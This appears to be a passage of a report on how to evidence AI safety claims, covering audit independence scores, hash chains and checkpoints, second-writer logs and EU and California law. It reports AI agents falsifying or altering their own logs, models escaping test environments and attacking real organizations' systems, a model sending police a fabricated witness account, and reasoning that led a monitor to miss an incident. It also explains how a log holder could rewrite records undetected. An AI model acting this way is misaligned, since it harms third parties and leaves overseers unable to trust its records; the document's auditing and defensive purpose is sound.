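*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and compares the public evidence on ten models. It recommends reporting three layers of evidence separately: capability, behavioral robustness (whether safe behavior holds up under attack) and governance disclosure (what the developer documents). In the comparison, models with open and closed weights differed most in governance disclosure, so a combined safety score could reflect documentation more than behavior. Ten models were too few to show whether capability and robustness rise together.

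They also have a rule for incomplete evidence, much like right-scaling. They record the result of an attack on a model with the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the method of judging success. If a source omits these details, they keep only a narrower claim without the numerical result.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence. They designed their protocol for audits of AI agents, including audits in which another AI does some of the checking, but it also suits a safety claim that rests on an agent's logs. Each audit gets three scores from 0 to 3:

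| Score | Principal (P): who controls the auditor? | Substrate (S): what do the two AI systems share? | Evidence (E): who could have altered the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The provider or operator, which controls the logs |
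| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Nobody after the entries are signed and an outsider has witnessed them, though the provider could have invented them beforehand |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component; or the auditor uses fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Nobody, unless they can defeat the secure hardware or cryptographic proof that shows which code produced the records |

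The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If either side will not disclose which models and tools it uses, S cannot exceed 1. E is the lowest score among the records that the conclusion depends on, so one unsigned log can lower E even if the other records are well protected.

The substrate score is the least familiar, but it is based on a simple calculation. If an AI agent and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If each has a miss rate of *p* and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss a fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

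Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate *ρ* from an earlier study, in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, so about 5% of faults would get past both systems. An auditor from a different vendor would catch only about half of the faults that the agent missed, compared with 90% if its errors were independent of the agent's. They assume a much higher correlation for an auditor from the same model family, which would catch about 10%. The estimate is rough because the judges in that study were scoring text rather than auditing anything.

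### One complete tag

Suppose a developer publishes a claim about Heron-2, a fictional office agent. The developer hires an outside evaluator, who works from the developer's unsigned logs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its normal safeguards on, Heron-2 took no unapproved action in 400 simulated office tasks |
| Model and dates | Checkpoint 2.1.4, with email and file tools; tested March 2–6, 2026 |
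| Kind of evidence | Measurement of behavior, one attempt per task |
| Producer | The developer's test team |
| Record | Action logs from the developer's servers, unsigned |
| Coverage | 412 runs started; the team left out 12 because the simulator crashed |
| Checker and access | Outside evaluator, paid by the developer; read all 400 logs with the help of another vendor's model and its own tools; did not see the 12 crashed runs or the servers |
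| Redactions | Attack instructions hidden in 35 tasks, because they also work on other products; the evaluator read them and agrees |
| Disclosure tier | 2 requested; no panel has reviewed it |
| Independence | P = 2, S = 2, E = 1, so the grade is 1 |
| Expiry | September 6, 2026, or any change to the checkpoint, tools or safeguards |
| Tag written by | The evaluator, March 20, 2026 |

The coverage entry may be the most useful line here. By Kaur's method, a clean result on 400 independent tasks means the failure rate is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. But if Heron-2 had misbehaved in all 12 crashed runs, the observed rate would be 2.9%, so a careful reader would ask for the logs of those runs first.

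The evaluator's own work cannot determine the disclosure tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar from the panel anyone who had received funding from the developer in the previous 24 months, but Ghanem and Al-Bander give a paid outside firm two points out of three.

The grade is 1 because the developer could have rewritten its logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model shows how much this could matter. It covers four kinds of fault: a planted instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the audited agent and the auditing agent. In the model, an audit can't detect a fault if its evidence score is too low for that kind of fault. Otherwise, the chance that it detects and reports the fault is usually the chance that the auditor catches it multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it.

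For the Heron-2 audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander would put those chances at 50.9% and 90%, which gives 46% for each of the first two faults. The other two faults need an evidence score of at least 2, so their chance is zero. If the developer hired the same evaluator but had its logs signed and witnessed, the worst result would rise from zero to 46%. If it kept its unsigned logs and a regulator appointed the evaluator, the chance for each of the first two faults would rise to 51%, but the worst result would still be zero. The nonzero percentages depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, while the zeros depend only on their assumption that some faults leave no trace in a log that the provider can rewrite.

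### Should the lowest score be the grade?

Taking the minimum score guards against a company that wants an undeserved pass, because such a company needs only one weak point. It could control the auditor, supply an auditing model with the same blind spots as the model being audited, or alter the evidence. High scores elsewhere don't make up for any of these, and an average would hide the problem.

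Ghanem and Al-Bander checked this by comparing several ways of combining the scores with the worst-case detection rate in their model, across all 64 possible combinations of scores. Taking the minimum gave an audit too much credit in 27% of combinations, and averaging did so in 92%. Multiplying the scores gave too much credit in only 16%, but too little in 34%, compared with 23% for the minimum. This is good evidence against averaging, at least within the model. It is weaker evidence for the minimum, which they say they keep partly because it is easy to read.

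Using the minimum also requires a 2 to mean the same on each scale, which nothing guarantees. Splitting one level of the evidence scale into two would change some grades even if the audits stayed the same. The results also depend on how the model treats self-review. If self-review has a 20% chance of reporting a fault, instead of none, the average ranks audits better than the minimum does.

The single grade also leaves out a lot. Audits with a grade of 1 have worst-case detection rates from zero to 52%. The best of them scores (1, 3, 3) because it uses an internal team with an unrelated AI system and strongly protected records. In the model, it does better than an audit that scores (2, 2, 2), which has a higher grade but detects 46%.

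The minimum is therefore a sensible warning if the developer may be trying to deceive, but a poor way to rank audits that look for honest mistakes, where an unrelated checking system can make up for a less independent team. A better rule for most safety claims would be to require an evidence score of at least 2 whenever somebody could gain by rewriting the logs, and to judge the other two scores together. Under either rule, the tag should show all three scores, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require.

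None of the three scores measures whether the test was any good. An auditor could earn a perfect grade for checking something irrelevant.

### Keeping tags honest and up to date

Tags are easier to compare if software can read them. Batzner and colleagues created a common format for evaluation results and a public repository that covers more than 22,000 models. Each record shows whether a result was copied from a paper or leaderboard or came directly from a test run, and whether the model's developer or a third party ran the test. These labels are useful but too coarse for safety claims, since "third party" could mean a regulator or a firm that the developer pays.

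*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used this repository to examine about 102,000 published results. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

Both projects let contributors leave fields blank. Reuel and colleagues think long mandatory forms would put people off, as earlier documentation schemes did. Optional fields are reasonable for a public archive of test scores, but in a tag that supports a release decision, a blank should count against the claim, just as undisclosed models and tools limit the S score.

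Software also needs to follow the links between claims and records. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards organization W3C, provides a general vocabulary for these links. It describes entities (things such as files), the activities that create or use them, and the agents responsible. For Heron-2, the test run is an activity that produced the logs, and the developer is the responsible agent. The score derives from the logs, and the published claim derives from the score. If a log later proved faulty, a program could list every claim that depends on it. Dublin Core, the metadata standards organization, describes an entity as having "fixed aspects". By that definition, the February and March versions of Anthropic's report are separate entities, and each needs its own tag.

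A developer can enter false information in any format or vocabulary. Tags that developers give themselves are the weakest, so someone else should fill in, or at least check, the fields about independence, access and redactions. Ghanem and Al-Bander list what an outsider can use to do this: contracts and payment records for P, the configuration that was actually running for S, and a sample of records to regrade for E.

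The checker may also find unintentional mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues state in their sample submission that they have not estimated the automated judge's error rate, yet the panel has a figure for how often the judge disagreed with human raters. Sometimes the two sides will disagree, and a tag should then carry both views. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, its announcement of the 2025 report, Anthropic's team largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern.

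Tags also go out of date. Batzner and colleagues do not allow anyone to edit a record after the repository accepts it. Contributors have to add a correction or a retraction, which preserves what earlier readers saw. Reuel and colleagues include an optional field for whether a model or test is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but the card omits the field if nobody fills it in. Readers could easily take its absence to mean that nothing has changed. It would be safer for a tag to lapse on its expiry date unless somebody renews it, so that neglecting the tag weakens the claim.

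## How to keep an audit trail that outsiders can trust

The hypothetical Heron-2 audit got a grade of 1 because the developer could have rewritten its own logs. A developer can fix that with standard cryptography and an outsider who agrees to store a short string of characters. Showing that the logs contain everything that happened is much harder, and cryptography alone can't do it.

### What to record

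*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live that day, what instructions it had, and who approved it. In many companies, staff would have to piece this together from configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the bank instead record each step in a shared log as it happens.

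| Stage | Events to record | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dataset registered; training run started or ended; checkpoint saved | Dataset version and license, code version, settings, hash of the weights |
| Evaluation | Evaluation run | Results, version of the test, known limitations |
| Decisions | Approval; risk waiver; attestation | Who decided, why, for which model, on what conditions |
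| Deployment | Deployment started or completed; rollout changed; configuration changed | Where the model went live, its prompts, tools and safeguards, who can reverse the release |
| Operation | Use of the model; safeguard triggered; incident opened or resolved | Time and scale of use, who handled the incident, what they changed |

A risk waiver is permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete. Engineers' tools already record most of the training details, so the main change is recording decisions in the same log.

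The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the training, release and monitoring software write an entry for each event, and staff fill in a short form for each approval or waiver. The store layer keeps the entries in order and allows only additions. The use layer lets auditors check that the log is intact and find, for example, everything about one checkpoint. They can search this way because all entries share a few core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

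An industry or regulator could add its own rules, such as requiring approval before deploying a high-risk system. Software could then list every deployment without prior approval. But the log would show only that the approval came first, not whether the approver had read the evaluation.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of the design to show that it is feasible. They leave for later research how developers and auditors would use such logs in practice.

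### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

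A toy version is easier to follow. Start at 100. For each entry, multiply the previous value by 31, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits. (A real hash covers the whole text, and this toy rule would be trivial to cheat.)

| Entry | Original chain | After someone changes 12 to 9 and recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation starts with 40 tasks | 140 | 140 |
| Model solves 12 tasks | 352 | 349 |
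| Employee 7 approves release | 919 | 826 |

The second value comes from 31 × 140 + 12 = 4,352. Suppose somebody wants the model to look less capable and changes the 12 to a 9. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 349, which doesn't match the stored 352. If the culprit also replaces 352 with 349, the third value should become 826, but the log still has 919. Deleting the second entry would also leave the third value mismatched.

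However, someone who controls the whole log can also recalculate every later value. The altered chain then ends in 826 and passes every check. They could also delete the last entry, since the first two form a valid chain on their own. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. When one party controls the log, this is true only if the auditor got the final value from another source.

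**Digital signatures** show who wrote an entry. The writer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the entry's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the text hasn't changed since. An intruder without the private key therefore can't rewrite the log unnoticed.

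Whoever holds the signing key can change the log and sign the new version, so a developer's signature on its own log protects it from tampering by others but not by the developer. Ojewale and colleagues suggest separate keys for each writer or organization. This helps if different people hold the keys, because a research team then could not forge an approval that only the authorization server can sign.

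### How to prove that one entry belongs to a log

An auditor checking one entry against the final value of a hash chain has to recompute the hashes of every entry after it. This is slow for a big log, and the developer may not want to reveal all those entries.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check that an entry is in a log without reading the other entries or rehashing the whole log. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash remains, called the root. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software combines the hashes of A and B into one joint hash, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two joint hashes together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, the developer gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines it with the hash of D to get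 their joint hash, and combines that with the joint hash of A and B. If the result matches the root, C is in the log.

Proving that an entry belongs to a log takes one more hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries and 21 are enough for twice that many, so the proof for a log of 1.2 million entries takes 21 hashes (a few entries may need fewer). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 672 bytes, whereas a list of all 1.2 million hashes would take 38.4 million bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added at the end.

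### Why an outsider must hold a log checkpoint

These checks need a trustworthy final hash or root to compare against. A log checkpoint is a copy of that value, with the number of entries and the time. The developer should regularly send one to a party it doesn't control, such as an auditor, a regulator or a public timestamping service.

Suppose a regulator in the toy example holds the log checkpoint "3 entries, 919". The altered log ends in 826, so the regulator can tell that somebody changed it. The shortened log has two entries and ends in 352, so it doesn't match the checkpoint either. If the developer held the only copy of the checkpoint, it could replace the checkpoint along with the log. The developer gives up little by sharing the checkpoint, because the root of a large log reveals practically nothing about the entries.

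A log checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the outsider received it. If the developer sends one every midnight, it has up to a day to rewrite an awkward entry, so logs of risky tests need more frequent log checkpoints. A developer could also keep two versions of the log and send different log checkpoints to different outsiders, who would catch this only by comparing them. Nor can a log checkpoint show that an entry was true when it was written. If a manager records an approval that was never given, the next log checkpoint can include it and still be valid.

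### An intact log can still have gaps

An audit trail has integrity if nobody has altered the recorded entries, and it is complete if every relevant event was recorded and handed over. Hashes, signatures and log checkpoints protect integrity, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

The Next Web describes a large gap of this kind in its article on Anthropic's contractors. About 50,000 people had used the company's models through its human feedback platforms, generating around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic. According to The Next Web, finding that traffic later would have required going back to the raw transcripts. A hash chain over the log of flagged requests would still have passed verification despite the missing entries. A better safeguard is to compare counts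 from different systems, since a filter that records no alerts over millions of exchanges has probably stopped working.

Zhao gives three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support a claim that every action of an agent followed a policy:

1. **An independent record covers the actions.** Somebody other than the agent and the team that runs it must keep a record that would show any violation.
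2. **Authorization is tied to each action.** If the policy requires a person's approval, the independent record must show what that person approved, including details such as the recipient of a file.
3. **The auditor tests completeness separately from integrity.** A log that passes every cryptographic check may still lack entries.

Zhao extends the earlier argument about the unapproved email that an agent left out of its log to prove that an auditor can't support a claim unless these conditions hold. If two possible histories leave the auditor with identical records, and the claim is true in only one of them, the auditor can't support it. The unlogged email example proves that the first condition is necessary.

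For the second, suppose a person approved every action, but only the agent's own interface recorded one of the approvals. The record would look the same if nobody had given that approval and the interface had recorded a confirmation anyway. The same problem arises if an independent server recorded the approval without its details, because the person may have approved sending the file to someone else.

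The log with the missing email illustrates the third. It would still pass verification if it were signed and chained and an outsider held a checkpoint of it, because all three methods cover only the entries that the agent supplied.

These results are strict because they concern an auditor who must never be wrong. An auditor who accepts some risk of error could still treat a partial independent record as good evidence. Meeting the conditions is also not enough. A mail gateway's log covers the external emails in Zhao's example, but it would miss any files the agent sent by another route.

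One objection to the second condition is that people who must approve every action will soon approve without looking. Zhao proposes letting a person approve a defined batch instead, such as a list of documents for one recipient, which an auditor can still check.

Technical standards do not yet meet these conditions. Zhao discusses a September 2026 draft on AI agent identity from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft would require tamper-evident audit records. The records' minimum fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. The group is still revising the draft, which creates no legal duty.

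### Why the log needs a second writer

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how well a log can be checked when its only writer is the harness, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 falsified logs passed the hash chain's check.

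They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, loses information even when nobody tampers with its logs. If the model requests several actions in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the logs were missing requests, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

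Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to spot the altered ones:

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most tampering, but it also wrongly flagged about two in five of the unaltered logs. The changes were designed to be hard to spot, so clumsier tampering might have been caught more often.

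Dai and colleagues then had a separate program keep its own log, which the harness could not edit. This second log recorded every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Anything found only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or altered. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 deliberate falsifications. In a further test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

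The second writer should record actions as well as messages. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before the model or the harness's log received it, so the message log contained the same false pass. But the second writer had also recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the false pass in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The experiments used tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. Dai and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the second log with the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched exactly. This check would be much weaker for a frontier developer testing its own model, because the developer is also the provider. A second log kept by the developer would still catch a faulty harness or a deceptive agent, but an outside evaluator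 or a cloud company would have to keep the log to guard against a dishonest developer.

Anthropic has described cases in which AI agents altered records or mislabeled a transcript, so the writer of a record should not be its subject.

Even an accurate transcript contains a lot of the model's own testimony. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real computer systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on the models' stated beliefs. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

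### What "none found" depends on

Those attacks also show how hard it is to search a developer's logs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, and Anthropic started looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found three incidents in which models had broken into real organizations' systems. The tests should have had no internet connection, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured.

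The review relied on a search by AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering others for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

| Search | What it covered | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Three incidents |
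| August | Transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident |
| Published September 9 | About 481 million transcripts, including many other tests, training environments and logs of subagents | The same four, and nothing else as severe |
| Published October 9 | Tests connected to the web, internal use and training environments | Further cases that Anthropic considers much less severe |

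Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before its biggest scan, although The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, implies that the scan found them. Anthropic learned of the fourth because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

A statement that a developer "found no other incidents" depends on several choices:

**Records searched.** In July, Anthropic looked only at runs where it thought internet access was possible, but it misidentified those runs. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the company later extended its review from tests that were supposed to be offline to tests that used real websites.

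The scan first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. The filter would have excluded an incident without any of those signs.

Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts. It identified the four known incidents again, which is a useful check on the method, although four cases from one partner's tests are a small sample. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the incident with Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

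An audit trail should state what counted as an incident. In September, Anthropic reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity". In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Both reports can be accurate because the second used a lower threshold, but someone who read only the first might have concluded that nothing else had happened.

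A developer that reports a clean search should publish all four choices and how many known cases the search found.

A second system keeping its own log would have made this search much easier. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. A log of every outgoing connection would show whether a supposedly offline test had reached the internet, so investigators wouldn't have to guess which transcripts to read. They would still need the transcripts to find out what the model did and why.

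### How long to keep logs, and what to leave out

The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that deleted its test transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence by then. Anthropic found one of the October cases sooner. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness account of a homicide, and Anthropic discovered this on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

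Two cases suggest that a few months is too short to keep transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, though they can't establish the right retention period. Whatever minimum the law sets, a developer could reasonably keep them for as long as it uses the model or cites the results, and stop all deletion when an investigation begins. The log should also record each deletion so that an auditor can tell a planned deletion from a loss.

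The cryptographic part takes little storage. Hashes for all 481 million transcripts would take about 15 gigabytes, and a proof that one transcript belonged to the set would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. A second log takes more space. In the third-vendor runs that Dai and colleagues used for their strictest test, it had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. The researchers actually stored 2.78 times as much, because they kept every version of the files that two of the harnesses rewrote in full at every step.

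Searching the logs may well be the biggest expense. According to The Next Web, almost no other developer could carry out a scan as large as Anthropic's. Good identifiers would reduce the cost by letting an investigator go straight to the runs of one model in one test environment.

Full transcripts also create a privacy problem, since even safety tests can pick up strangers' data. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the model got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real records. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimizing personal content, preferring metadata (such as the time and the model version) to raw text, and restricting access to the fuller logs. They also recommend recording everyone who inspects the logs, and warn against using the logs to surveil workers or users. Zhao would limit the second writer's log to the fields needed to apply the decision rule.

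A company can delete personal data without breaking the chain if the main log holds only a hash of each transcript and the transcript itself is stored elsewhere. After a deletion, the chain can still be verified, and anyone with a surviving copy of the transcript can prove that it is genuine. Short entries need extra care, because someone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number. The usual solution is to add a long random value to the entry before hashing, and to delete that value together with the entry.

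Once text is deleted, nobody can search it for a kind of incident that the company hadn't thought of at the time. For tests of dangerous abilities, this is a strong argument for keeping the full transcripts under tight access controls. Metadata and a short retention period are easier to defend for ordinary conversations.

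## What the law already requires developers to record and disclose

The law now requires frontier developers to document their safety tests and publish some of the results. They can meet most of these requirements with documents they write themselves, and outsiders usually see the transcripts behind those documents only if a regulator asks for them.

The main rules come from three laws and a voluntary accord. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already bind frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Six companies signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026.

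### Europe's logging duty

Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on its capabilities. The category includes remote biometric identification (picking out a face in a crowd, for example), some AI for courts, and AI in certain regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help identify a dangerous situation or a substantial modification, or that matter for monitoring the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 19 governs how long providers keep their logs.

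Most of the evidence behind frontier safety claims falls outside this duty. Article 12 does not cover a test of whether a model can help make a weapon just because the model is powerful. Nor does it require signatures, a second writer or a log checkpoint held by an outsider. A provider could comply with an unsigned log that only the provider controls, like the one in the Heron-2 example.

The duty also starts later than lawmakers first planned. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, gives these dates for the part of the Act that contains Articles 12 and 19:

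| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Intended for public authorities | Providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030 |

The third row could matter for years, because a company that starts selling a system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it would not have to add logging unless the system was intended for public authorities.

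### What Europe requires for general-purpose models

Of the EU AI Act's rules, those for general-purpose AI models bind frontier developers most directly. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

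Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and give the results of its evaluations. Developers must provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 adds evaluation duties for models with systemic risk.

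The public gets much less, because Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training but not of the safety tests. Businesses that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents about its capabilities and limitations, and developers can protect trade secrets in these documents. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

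Article 53 requires developers to document the testing process and results, but it doesn't mention transcripts. The developer of the hypothetical model that solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges could describe the challenges and report the score without including transcripts of the 28 failures. A regulator reading that documentation would know no more about the failures than a reader of a system card does.

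Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter deals with the use of outside evaluators and with model reports, in which a developer sets out its safety case for the AI Office. Developers can decline to follow the Code, but Article 53 then requires them to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code is therefore less optional than the White House accord, because developers who decline it still have the same legal duties.

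### How the Commission can ask for more

The Commission has had two main ways to look behind a developer's documentation since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act already requires and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This wording is broad enough to include transcripts. If a developer reported that its model had completed fewer than 10 of 50 research tasks, the Commission could ask for the logs of all 50 and a list of abandoned runs, provided it needed them to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, and set a deadline.

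Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to test a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may request access through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

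A new test shows what the model can do under conditions that the Commission chooses, while the old transcripts show what the developer knew when it decided to release the model. An investigator who doubts a published claim would want both, because a model could pass the new test even if the developer had misdescribed the old one.

An implementing regulation sets out the detailed procedure and partly determines how much technical access the Commission gets. According to the law firm CMS, the draft allowed the Commission to require access to model weights and to the infrastructure hosting the model. The adopted text on EUR-Lex covers access to models, the selection of independent experts, and safeguards for developers facing fines.

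Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing to provide documents or access carries the same maximum.

The word "incomplete" makes a missing log an offense even if every log the developer hands over is genuine. The Commission would still have to discover that something was missing, which is hard if the developer keeps the only record of its tests.

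Article 101 also allows a developer to be fined for giving the Commission false information. A false sentence in a system card would trigger this part of the article only if the developer repeated it in a reply to the Commission.

Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the Commission uses these powers. Articles 91 and 92 don't require it to announce a request, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it has made none. Under Article 101, information about fines goes to a board of member states "as appropriate".

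### Stronger powers over chatbots and agents

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office much stronger powers over some AI systems than Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission over models. It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model is the obvious case. (There are exceptions, including certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.)

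The new Article 75a lets AI Office officials inspect a company on site or remotely. They may examine and copy its data in any medium, seal records during the inspection, and question staff and record their answers. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its systems and to retain all data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. It can appoint independent external experts and auditors to help.

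A retention order could stop a company from deleting evidence under a routine deletion policy, but it can't restore what the company has already deleted. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement. A developer that deletes transcripts after a few months would no longer have them for most of that period.

The power to enter premises applies only to property in the EU. For a developer with its offices and servers in California, the AI Office would have to rely on remote inspection, orders for access, and penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

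The AI Office can also start with a simple request, which the company is free to ignore, although any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the Office adopts a formal decision instead, the company has to answer and can be fined for leaving information out.

Suppose Heron-2 ran on its developer's own general-purpose model, and the AI Office suspected that the agent broke the Act. The AI Office could order the developer to keep the logs of all 412 test runs, including the 12 that crashed, and send its own auditor to read them. That would raise the audit's score for who controls the auditor from 2 to 3. The AI Office can reclaim its costs from a company that has broken the rules, but the company doesn't choose the auditor. The evidence score would still be 1, because the developer could have rewritten its unsigned logs before the order arrived.

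The AI Office has these powers to supervise AI systems, but the most important safety claims are about models. The same transcripts can be evidence about both. Article 75a restricts use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole AI Act, so the AI Office could probably use logs from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model. A court might read the restriction more narrowly.

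People outside government can prompt an investigation without seeing what it finds. Article 75a lets the AI Office act on a complaint. For models, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its own work. This is the closest the Act comes to giving outside scientists access to a developer's records, but the Commission decides whether to make the request. Confidentiality rules protect whatever the developer hands over.

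### California's rules on redaction and false statements

SB 53 does more than the EU's rules to control what a developer tells the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the United States. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have more duties.

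Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved.

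Because the law requires only a summary, a large developer could comply by giving roughly as much detail as system cards already do, which is too little for readers to check the claims. The developer also has to disclose much less about its evaluators than an evidence tag would include, and it could describe even a review as limited as METR's in 2025 as third-party involvement.

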